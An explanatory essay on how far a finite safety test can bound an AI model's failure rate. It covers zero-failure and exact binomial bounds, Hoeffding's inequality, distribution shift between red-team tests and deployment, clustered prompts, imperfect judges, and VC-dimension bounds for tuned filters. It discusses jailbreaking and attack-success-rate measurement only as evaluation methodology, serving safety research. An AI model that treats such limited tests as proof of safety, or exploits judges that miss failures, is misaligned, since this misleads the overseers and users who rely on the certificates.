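# What a finite test can certify about an AI model when deployment differs from the test

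## What it means to certify a model's behaviour from a test

A statistical certificate for an AI model is an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves, calculated from a finite number of test runs, with a known chance of being wrong. A factory inspector uses the same reasoning to limit the share of defects in a batch after examining a sample. Certificates appeal to AI developers because nobody can try every input. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a model, and that regulators have begun to treat those evaluations as their main empirical evidence. But a certificate is fairly easy to compute and much harder to rely on after release, because the people who use the model are mostly not the people who tested it, and they ask it different things.

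Suppose a developer has a chat assistant ready for release. The developer's testers have collected a large stock of prompts meant to provoke bad answers. The developer draws 3,000 of them at random, runs each once, and finds no failures. The developer now wants to tell customers and regulators, with 95% confidence, how rarely the assistant will fail in use. The test is large by public standards, because the eight widely used evaluation suites that Kaur audited contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts.

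### Models, judges and distributions

Here, a model is a map from inputs to outputs, and the map may be random, since the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the response as a function of the prompt and a configuration, which includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is) and other settings. A developer who changes the configuration after the test has a different model in the statistical sense.

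A judge is a rule that takes a prompt and its answer and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. It can be a person, a script that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the standard it is supposed to apply, which they treat as an oracle that is always right, and they warn that real judges are often highly imperfect. A certificate covers failures as the judge counts them, so if the judge misses half of the real failures, the certificate does not cover that half.

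The developer draws test inputs from one probability distribution, the test distribution T. In use, the model receives inputs from another, the deployment distribution D. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, illustrates the gap between them with a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

Write $q(x)$ for the chance that the model fails on input $x$. The failure rate under a distribution is the average of $q$ over inputs drawn from it:

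$$p_T=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}[q(x)],\qquad p_D=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[q(x)].$$

If the model treats a given input the same way in both settings, $q$ is the same function in both averages and only the weights differ. A failure rate therefore depends on the weights as well as the model. Kaur points out that changing the scoring rule or the method of choosing prompts changes the failure rate even when the model stays the same.

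Two configurations with nearly the same average failure rate can also pose quite different risks to someone who sends a particular prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful requests through a model at a range of temperatures and estimated, for each request, how often a single attempt would get a harmful answer. The average over all requests stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual requests spread out over many more values as the temperature rose.

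The developer also has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur cites the model card (the summary of test results) that Anthropic published for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four of the prompts led to an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual answers, but the card does not give enough information to calculate the failure rate per answer. The chat-assistant example avoids this problem because each prompt gets one answer and one verdict.

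### The certificate

A test can support a certificate only if the developer samples independently, which means drawing each input from T without regard to earlier inputs or the model's answers to them. A skilled attacker instead adapts each input to the model's last answer. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run only one trial.

Independent sampling also requires a population to sample from. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish "benchmark accuracy", performance on one fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. On the fixed set of 3,000 prompts, the developer already knows the result and is uncertain only about whether a second run would match it. Certificates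 concern the wider universe, so they have to allow for the choice of questions as well as the model's inconsistency. These two sources of variation are separate. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the work, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of language models scored about 83% on average. The models answered each question more consistently on one task, a set of word problems about simple tables, than on the other, but their performance on it varied more from one question to the next.

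Now let $S$ be the results of a test on $n$ inputs drawn independently from T. A certificate is a number $U(S)$, computed from those results by a rule the developer fixed beforehand, such that

$$\Pr_{S\sim T^n}\big[\,p_T\le U(S)\,\big]\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

whatever the true value of $p_T$ happens to be. Delta is the permitted probability that the certificate is false because the sample was unlucky. For a 95% certificate it is 0.05. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains the need for such an allowance by the "luck of the draw": a random sample may turn out very unrepresentative, and no analysis can exclude that altogether.

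*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) contains an unusually careful certificate. The model reads a very long stream of events. Each trial is a stretch of text holding about 43,700 events, and it passes only if the model reads every event correctly. The certificate is a 95% lower limit on the chance that a fresh stretch passes. The researchers fixed the random draws before the run and carried nothing over from one stretch to the next. Errors within a stretch may depend on each other without invalidating the result, because each stretch counts as one trial. The certificate applies only to one model on one version of one task, at a stated length of text.

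The 95% describes how $U(S)$ varies across possible draws of prompts while $p_T$ stays fixed, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the model is safe. Suppose a laboratory builds only models whose failure rate is above the level it hopes to certify. Each test then has at most a 5% chance of yielding a certificate at or below that level, as the formula requires, but every such certificate is false.

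Calculating the probability that a model is acceptable after a clean test requires a prior, meaning a judgement of how likely that was before the test. Kaur works through a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answer, comparing a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts with one that fails once in 2,000. The clean result multiplies the odds in favour of the worse model by 0.77. Given the same test and the same certificate, someone who began at even odds should now put the probability of having the worse model at about 44%, while someone who began at nine to one in favour of the worse model should put it at 87%.

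### Three claims that a clean test seems to support

After 3,000 prompts without a failure, the developer might claim that the assistant's average failure rate is below some number, that it will not fail in its next $N$ uses, or that no input would make it fail. People easily confuse these claims, but a random sample supports them to very different degrees.

A certificate gives the claim about the average, $p_T\le u$, which can hold even if the model often fails on some types of prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a type on which the assistant fails half the time, and the assistant never fails on anything else, its overall failure rate is one in 2,000. That rate may be excellent for most users, but people who send prompts of that type still get a failure half the time.

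Whether the assistant will get through $N$ uses without a failure depends on both $N$ and the assistant. At a failure rate of one in a million, a thousand uses will most likely pass without a failure, while ten million will produce ten failures on average. A random sample provides evidence only about the failure rate, so it can support only a probability of no failure for a stated $N$. That evidence is weak when $N$ is much larger than the number of test prompts, as it is for any popular product.

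The claim that no failing input exists covers every $x$, however improbable, so one failure refutes it but no number of acceptable answers can establish it. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) illustrates why with an urn containing marbles of a known number of types. After enough random draws, a person can be more than 99% sure of having seen every type except some that together make up less than 1% of the marbles. There may still be many unseen types, and further draws only shrink the share of the urn they could occupy.

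As Servedio notes, ruling out very rare "corner cases" may take exposure to all possible instances. That is infeasible for a chat assistant, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows $10^{100}$ prompts just twenty tokens long. Kaur reaches the same conclusion by weighing the evidence. When a harmful output is rare, a model that can produce it is almost as likely to pass the test as one that cannot, so a pass barely changes the odds between them at any feasible test size. Showing that a model cannot produce such an output requires grounds other than sampling, such as a proof about how the system works.

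### Red-teaming and the shared-distribution assumption

The prompts in the example came from red-teaming, a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model misbehave. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, describes it as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". Chouldechova and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include jailbreaking, where the attacker rewords a request or alters the model's settings to get past its refusals. They also say that red-teamers traditionally looked for qualitative information about which attacks work, but increasingly report an attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

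Red-teamers are not usually trying to measure how often a model fails, so their success rate cannot simply be put into the formula for a certificate as an estimate of the failure rate. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, identifies red-teamers' main objective as covering a system's entire "harm surface", the full range of ways in which it can do damage. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises current practice because exercises end as soon as harmful content appears. A team that stops at its first success has shown that a failing input exists, but it has not measured a failure rate under D or any other distribution.

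In the example, the developer drew the test prompts at random from a stock of prompts, so T is well defined and the developer can obtain a certificate for $p_T$. To turn it into a certificate for $p_D$, the developer needs a linking assumption, a premise that relates D to T closely enough for the test to be informative about deployment. The simplest is the shared-distribution assumption that T and D are the same, which makes the test inputs a random sample of deployment inputs. If the model also behaves on each input as it did in the test, $p_T$ equals $p_D$ and the same certificate holds for $p_D$.

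The assumption that a model is tested and deployed on the same distribution comes from learning theory. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) compared frequencies in a sample with probabilities under the measure that generated it. Valiant allowed any distribution for a learner's examples but measured the learner's errors under that same distribution. Servedio defends the assumption as natural with the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest, where what it learned may be useless. The example is also a warning, because a released model may well be in the animal's position.

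Evaluators use a related but looser notion, external validity, which NAAIMES defines as whether results obtained under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to demonstrate it for their model evaluations. NAAIMES advises evaluators to reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". This is sensible advice for designing a test, but the certificate formula has no term for a test that resembles deployment fairly well.

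The developer of the chat assistant has $n=3{,}000$ independent draws from T, zero failures, a judge and a configuration fixed in advance, and $\delta=0.05$. A short calculation from these gives a certificate on $p_T$, but customers and regulators care about $p_D$. The 3,000 answers without a failure are no evidence either way on whether prompts written before release to provoke bad answers are a random sample of what customers will type afterwards, because that depends on the customers.

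## Bounds on the failure rate of one fixed model

Suppose for now that the shared-distribution assumption holds, so a single failure rate $p$ describes both the test and deployment. Suppose also that the developer fixed the model, its configuration and the judge before seeing any results. A few lines of algebra then give the certificate for the chat assistant.

### From a clean test to the rule of three

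A model with failure rate $p$ gets through one random prompt without failing with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ independent prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Let $u$ be the failure rate at which that probability is exactly delta:

$$(1-u)^n=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u=1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

After a clean test, the developer announces that $p\le u$. The announcement is false only if the true rate exceeds $u$, and a model with a rate that high has less than a $\delta$ chance of a clean test. With $n=3{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, $u$ is 0.0998%, or about one prompt in 1,002.

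When $u$ is small, $\ln(1-u)\approx-u$, so $u\approx\ln(1/\delta)/n$. At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996. Rounding it to 3 gives the rule of three: after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is at most $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. They wanted surgeons to remember it both when they read about a complication rate of zero and when they had not yet had a disaster in their own practice.

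Under the same approximation, a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many prompts, so certifying 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean answers. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra prompts. With the same 3,000 prompts, the bound rises only to 0.15% at 99% confidence and 0.23% at 99.9%.

### Exact bounds and Hoeffding's inequality

If the test turns up $k$ failures, the same reasoning applies to the event "$k$ or fewer failures". The certificate is the rate $u$ at which that event has probability delta:

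$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. It has no simple formula for $k>0$, but a computer can calculate it instantly. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls it "essentially, perfectly tight", except for models with very low true failure rates. A test of 3,000 prompts can never yield a certificate below 0.0998%, so the certificate is never false for a model that fails less often than that.

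Many evaluators use a standard error instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for pass-or-fail scores, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. The formula works well for the mid-range scores of most capability tests. But when the test finds no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval has zero width, which would imply that the assistant never fails. Langford calls the general practice of building bounds from the observed variance "error-prone".

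Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, avoids that trap and needs no computer. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for sums of independent variables that each stay within a known range. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the chance that the observed rate falls short of the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to delta gives

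$$u=\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For the chat assistant that is 2.2%, more than twenty times the exact bound. The gap nearly disappears when failures are common:

| Failures in 3,000 prompts | Exact 95% bound | Hoeffding 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 2.23% |
| 1 | 0.16% | 2.27% |
| 10 | 0.56% | 2.57% |
| 1,500 | 51.5% | 52.2% |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose for low failure rates because it uses only the range of the outcomes, so it must hold even for the largest variance that range permits. A pass/fail outcome with failure probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p=1/2$ and shrinks towards zero as $p$ does. With 3,000 trials, the observed rate typically differs from the true one by about 0.9 percentage points when the true rate is 50%, but by only 0.06 points when it is 0.1%. For a model with a 2.2% failure rate, Hoeffding's inequality shows only that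 the chance of no failures in 3,000 trials is at most 5%, when the actual chance is about 4 in $10^{30}$.

When a test finds no failures, the exact bound also shrinks faster, like $1/n$ compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for Hoeffding's. A developer using Hoeffding's bound would need about 1.5 million answers without a failure to certify a failure rate of at most 0.1%. There is no reason to use it for rare failures with a yes-or-no verdict. It is useful when the judge gives graded scores between 0 and 1, which the binomial formula cannot handle, and in proofs, where a short formula is easier to work with.

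### Why the size of the model does not matter

These calculations do not depend on the number of parameters, even for models large enough to fit almost anything, because once the developer has fixed the model and the judge, each trial is a toss of a coin with bias $p$. A lookup table and a trillion-parameter network with the same failure rate therefore have the same distribution of failure counts. The calculations also hold when the model's answers are random, because $p$ averages over that randomness.

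Langford's theorem holds for every classifier and every distribution of examples, regardless of which set of classifiers the classifier came from. Langford notes that the only assumption nobody can verify is that the examples are independent draws from that distribution.

Capacity measures are necessary when the test data also help to choose the model, because the best of many versions may have passed every prompt partly by luck. A developer who keeps those 3,000 prompts out of training, tuning and selection can ignore capacity measures.

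### How far a clean result should move anyone

A certificate gives a ceiling on the failure rate, but a regulator may have a more pointed question, such as whether the new model really fails half as often as the old one. Kaur treats this as a contest between a worse rate $p_u$ and a better rate $p_s=rp_u$, where $r$ is usually one half. A clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the worse rate by

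$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n\approx e^{-np_u(1-r)}.$$

With failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the factor was 0.77 for 520 prompts and is 0.22 for the developer's 3,000. After those 3,000 prompts, someone who started at even odds would put the probability of having the worse model at 18%.

How small the factor should be depends on the stakes. Kaur derives a threshold $\tau=1/(LO_0)$, where $O_0$ is the prior odds of having the worse model and $L$ is the loss from releasing it divided by the loss from a needless delay. A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs a factor of 0.01. If the worse rate is 1%, 915 clean prompts are enough. If it is 0.1%, the regulator needs 9,204, three times as many as the developer has.

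Turning the formula around gives a boundary rate, below which no test of affordable size reaches the threshold:

$$p_{\min}\approx\frac{-\ln\tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)},$$

where $N_{\max}$ is the largest number of independent trials anyone could run. Kaur sets it at 100,000 and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. The boundary then lies at about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts. For anything rarer, Kaur argues, the field should stop building bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The number moves with the budget, the threshold and the ratio $r$, and a stricter judge, by counting more answers as failures, can lift a category of harm over the line. Kaur does not assert that any particular category, including help with chemical or biological weapons, lies below it.

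A test with exactly one failure follows a slightly different formula, $\Lambda_1=\Lambda_0^{(n-1)/n}/r$. The failure itself favours the worse model by a factor of $1/r$, while the other $n-1$ prompts still favour the better one. Kaur calculates a crossing rate at which the single failure and the clean sheet carry equally strong evidence, approximately

$$p^{\times}\approx\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}.$$

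In a test of 520 prompts, finding one failure and finding none are equally strong evidence when the model's failure rate is 0.133%. Below that rate, one failure is stronger evidence than none, and much stronger for very rare harms. Above it, finding none is stronger, which Kaur presents as an answer to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless.

The result is correct but easy to over-read. At twice the crossing rate, a single failure is not evidence either way, and beyond that it counts in the model's favour. If the worse rate is 1%, a model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is evidence in the model's favour, though weaker than no failures would be. Similarly, in the running example, with candidate rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a single failure among 3,000 prompts would multiply the odds in favour of the worse model by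 0.45.

The most practical part of the paper may be its table of "false-certification" probabilities, meaning the chance $(1-p)^n$ that a model with failure rate $p$ produces a clean sheet anyway. The selection below adds the developer's 3,000 prompts, using the same formula:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
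| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 97.0% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, one of the most cited sets of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 passes all of them 59.4% of the time. Kaur's name for these probabilities could mislead, because a clean run on AdvBench supports a certificate that the failure rate is at most 0.57%, which is true of a model with a 0.1% failure rate. It would be a mistake to read the clean run as proof that the rate is below 0.1%.

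Comparing two models takes more data than bounding one model's failure rate. A test of 299 prompts is enough to bound a single model's rate at 1%, but Kaur finds that an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight audited suites is close to that size, and neither is a certificate-sized test of 520 or 2,100 prompts.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that its core dates from a 1983 medical paper on the rule of three. The audit assumes the same harm rates for every suite, based on sparse published estimates, so it compares the benchmarks' sample sizes and not their quality. One of the eight suites measures refusals of harmless requests rather than harmful answers. Kaur expects the contrast between 1% and 0.01% to survive any plausible change in the assumptions, but not the exact power percentages.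 The false-certification table can be calculated without estimates, but deciding which row describes a real model requires them.

### Clustered prompts and repeated answers

So far, 3,000 prompts have meant 3,000 independent trials. Real test sets often contain families of prompts that someone wrote from one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Statisticians express the loss through the design effect,

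$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{\mathrm{DEFF}},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in a family and $\rho$ measures how strongly outcomes within a family go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely.

Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 25 variants of each of 120 templates drawn at random from the developer's stock. Even a $\rho$ of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4 and an effective sample of about 880. Using that sample size in the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.34%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. With the same $\rho$, that model gives a bound of about 0.20%.

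The developer cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test with no failures, because 3,000 identical outcomes contain no variation to analyse. The developer must either take a value from an earlier test that did produce failures or use a bound that does not require $\rho$. The average failure rate cannot exceed the chance that a random template produces at least one failure among its 25 variants. Since 120 independent templates produced no failures, the developer can bound that chance, and therefore the average failure rate, at 2.5%. This bound holds whatever the correlation, but it counts each template as only one trial.

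When questions are correlated within groups, ordinary standard errors can be much too small. Miller compared them with clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Because precision grows with the square root of the sample size, those questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages and 1.10 on another reading test, so evaluators have to measure the effect for each test.

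Several answers to one prompt form a cluster too. If the developer had sampled five answers to each of 600 prompts, the 3,000 clean answers would still guarantee only a 0.5% bound, the same as 600 trials. Miller similarly argues that standard errors are invalid if they are calculated by pooling all the answers as though they were separate questions. Extra answers reduce the noise within each question but not the variation between questions.

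The Claude 2 model card mixes the two units because it counts harmful prompts but not harmful answers. Kaur converts the four prompts out of 328 into a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. If each of the four produced at least one harmful answer, then between four and twenty of the 1,640 answers were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. The card reports that one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples, which suggests that answers to the same prompt are strongly correlated. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate, and none with the information on dependence needed to interpret it.

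*The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three samples per prompt. In that study, a single answer from the model Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 answers only 92.5% of the time. Repeated sampling helps identify which prompts are dangerous. But to certify the average failure rate, a developer who can collect only 3,000 answers does best to use 3,000 different prompts.

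### Errors by the judge

Clustering affects how precisely a test measures a failure rate, but the rate being measured also depends on the judge that decides which answers count as failures. Differences between judges can be much larger than the sampling error. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 requests and counted the requests with at least one successful jailbreak. Three automatic judges put the share at 100%, 80% and 50%, while inspection by hand put it at about 42%.

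Let $s$ be the judge's sensitivity, the chance that it flags a real failure, and $c$ its specificity, the chance that it passes an acceptable answer. The rate at which it flags answers is then

$$p_J=s\,p+(1-c)(1-p).$$

The formulas earlier in this section bound $p_J$, the flagged rate. Ignoring false alarms only makes a certificate too cautious, because they raise $p_J$, but ignoring missed failures can make it false. If the judge catches a fraction $s$ of real failures, $p_J$ is at least $sp$, where $p$ is the real failure rate, so a bound of $p_J\le u$ gives only $p\le u/s$. For the chat assistant, a bound of 0.1% on $p_J$ becomes a bound of 0.2% on $p$ if the judge catches half of all real failures, and 0.5% if it catches a fifth.

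*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language-model judge that checked automated agents handling customer transactions, and found a sensitivity of about 0.2, measured over types of failure. The study concludes that a judge's report of zero failures cannot bound the true rate without independent human labels. This is consistent with the formula, since an unknown $s$ could be close to zero, and then $u/s$ has no useful limit.

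Suppose the developer therefore collects 100 answers that people have confirmed as failures, and the judge flags 90 of them. The developer can split the 5% allowance for error equally between the judge and the test. With 2.5% for the judge, the Clopper-Pearson method again gives a lower bound of 82% on its sensitivity. With 2.5% for the test, the upper bound on the flagged rate is 0.123%. Dividing the second bound by the first gives a certified failure rate of at most 0.15%, with a total error probability of at most 5%. This is modestly higher than the bound that assumes a perfect judge.

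When the judge does flag something, evaluators can solve the equation for $p$ to estimate the true rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat p_J+\hat c-1}{\hat s+\hat c-1}.$$

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the test and the human-labelled calibration set. The labels can be expensive. In one of the paper's examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and narrowing the interval to ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers, however large the test is. A developer concerned with tenths of a percentage point needs a much more accurate judge or many more labels.

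The correction can also make the estimate worse. When the judge is little better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a finding from epidemiology that the corrected figure can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist in a shop's or site's catalogue, one estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. After a clean test, the estimator returns zero for a judge with perfect specificity and a negative number for any other, so the developer has to correct the bound instead of the estimate.

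*Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a procedure for testing whether a model's failure rate is below a stated limit. The procedure controls the chance of wrongly passing the model, even though the error rates of the judge that grades the model's outputs are estimates. The test needs a smaller sample when the judge is better, and a very reliable model can pass with a mediocre judge.

Having a model judge rate the same item repeatedly is a poor substitute for human labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item in an answer-checking benchmark ten times. The ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a judge that misreads an answer once tends to misread it every time.

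All these corrections assume that the judge is as accurate on the test answers as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that their estimator, unlike the alternatives they examined, stays unbiased when the two sets come from different distributions, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. The judge's accuracy did vary in the study of recommenders, where its error rate was 2.3% on films and 21.8% on Amazon products. After a clean test, the chat assistant's developer has no flagged failures to label and must get the 100 confirmed failures from somewhere else, perhaps an older version of the assistant. Those failures may be easier for the judge to detect than the ones the new version would produce.

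## VC dimension and certificates for models chosen with the test data

The 0.1% certificate for the chat assistant holds only if the developer fixed everything before the test. A developer may instead try several system prompts, tune a filter that blocks bad answers, move its threshold, and release whichever version did best on the 3,000 test prompts. The formula for one fixed model then doesn't apply, because that version may have done best partly by luck.

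Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares choosing a model with the test data to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot from each. A poor archer occasionally hits the bull's eye, so if enough poor archers shoot, at least one probably will. The same applies to choosing a system prompt. Suppose the developer has 20 prompts, and the assistant fails on 0.1% of inputs under every one. Each prompt then has a 5% chance of getting through the test with no failures. If they fail on unrelated inputs, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. The developer would then falsely certify that the assistant fails on at most 0.0998% of inputs under that prompt, slightly below the true rate of 0.1%.

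### The union bound

The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This is the union bound, and it repairs the certificate when the candidates are few. The developer gives each of $K$ candidates an allowance of $\delta/K$ instead of $\delta$. The chance that any of the $K$ certificates is false is then at most $\delta$, so the certificate for the released version is safe however the developer chose it. After a clean test it is

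$$u=1-\left(\frac{\delta}{K}\right)^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 20 system prompts and 3,000 test prompts, $u$ is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. It grows only with the logarithm of $K$, so it is 0.33% for a thousand candidates and 0.56% for a million. Prompt Risk Control, a method for choosing a system prompt under a certified limit on risk, similarly accounts for the number of candidates.

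Before the test, the developer has to list every version that the results could lead to, and then count all of them, including the ones that do badly. A developer who cannot write such a list can split the test prompts instead, using 1,500 to choose a version and the other 1,500 to certify it. At 95% confidence, a half-and-half split gives the same bound as a list of 20 candidates, here 0.2%. The split is better than any longer list, provided that 1,500 prompts are enough to make a good choice.

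### Counting patterns instead of candidates

Suppose a filter gives each of the 3,000 test answers a harm score and blocks those above an adjustable threshold. The formula gives no finite bound here, because there are infinitely many possible thresholds and $\ln K$ is infinite. But moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring scores doesn't change which answers are blocked, so the thresholds can produce at most 3,001 different patterns of blocked and unblocked answers.

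Vapnik and Chervonenkis built their theory on counts of this kind. Describe each candidate by a yes/no function that returns 1 on the test cases where it leads to a failure, and call the set of these functions $H$. (If the answers are random, a test case includes the random numbers behind them.) The growth function is the largest number of patterns that the class can produce on any $m$ cases:

$$\Pi_H(m)=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_m}\big|\{(h(x_1),\dots,h(x_m)):h\in H\}\big|.$$

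A class can label $m$ cases with 0s and 1s in at most $2^m$ ways. It shatters a set of $m$ cases if it produces all $2^m$ labellings. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

For example, straight lines in the plane, each labelling the points on one side 1 and those on the other side 0, have VC dimension at least 3. Three points that form a triangle show this. A line that misses the triangle gives all three the same label, and a line that cuts off one corner separates that point from the other two. Since either side can be labelled 1, lines can produce all eight labellings. Three points in a row would not work, because no line can separate the middle one from both ends, but the definition requires only one set that works.

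Lines cannot produce every labeling of any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. If the points form a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate the ends of one diagonal, labeled 1, from the ends of the other, labeled 0, because the point where the diagonals cross would have to lie on both sides of the line. If three or more points lie in a row, no line can separate a middle point from the points on either side of it. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore exactly 3.

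In $d$ dimensions, the corresponding class of flat boundaries has VC dimension $d+1$, which happens to equal the number of adjustable parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against taking this as a rule. A family of sine waves with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension, because a wave of high enough frequency can match any pattern of labels on suitably placed points.

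### Sauer's lemma and the uniform bound

A class with a finite VC dimension $d$ may still contain infinitely many functions, but it produces surprisingly few patterns. Sauer's lemma states that for $m\ge d$,

$$\Pi_H(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}\le\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^d.$$

*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) derives this limit from a lemma by Pajor: a class that produces $N$ patterns on a set of cases shatters at least $N$ subsets of that set, including the empty one. A class with VC dimension $d$ shatters no subset with more than $d$ members, so $N$ cannot exceed the number of subsets with $d$ or fewer members, which is the sum in the formula. With $d=10$ and 3,000 test prompts, the limit is about $10^{29}$ patterns. Without the limit, there could be $2^{3000}$, or about $10^{903}$.

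One standard result built on this count is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

$$p(h)\le\hat p(h)+\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(en/d)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\hat p(h)$ is the observed failure rate and $p(h)$ the true one. Because the bound covers the whole class at once, it covers whichever member the developer picks.

The proof bounds the worst gap, the largest amount by which the true rate of any model in the class exceeds its observed rate. Replacing one test case changes the worst gap by at most $1/n$. McDiarmid's inequality, which generalizes Hoeffding's, then implies that the worst gap exceeds its average by more than the last term of the bound with probability at most $\delta$.

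The average of the worst gap is harder to bound because it involves the true failure rates of infinitely many functions. Counting patterns on the test cases is not enough, since two filters that agree on all 3,000 cases can have different true rates. The solution is to imagine a second sample of $n$ cases from the same distribution, called the "ghost" sample, which, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out, nobody needs to draw. A function's true rate is its average rate over all possible ghost samples. The average worst gap is therefore no larger than the average worst difference between a function's rates on the two samples, and two finite samples allow only finitely many patterns.

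We then pair each real case with a ghost case and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping doesn't change the joint distribution of the samples. For any one pattern, the difference between the samples becomes an average of random plus and minus signs, which is usually close to zero. A union-bound argument over the patterns limits the largest of these averages to about $\sqrt{2\ln\Pi_H(n)/n}$, and applying Sauer's lemma gives the first square root in the bound.

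Suppose the developer's filter blocks an answer when a weighted sum of nine features passes a cut-off, and the developer uses the test data to set the weights. The class of such filters has a VC dimension of at most 10. With $n=3{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the first square root is 0.211 and the second is 0.022, so the bound adds about 0.23 to the observed rate. If no harmful answer got past the filter in the test, the developer could certify only that harmful answers get through less than 23.4% of the time.

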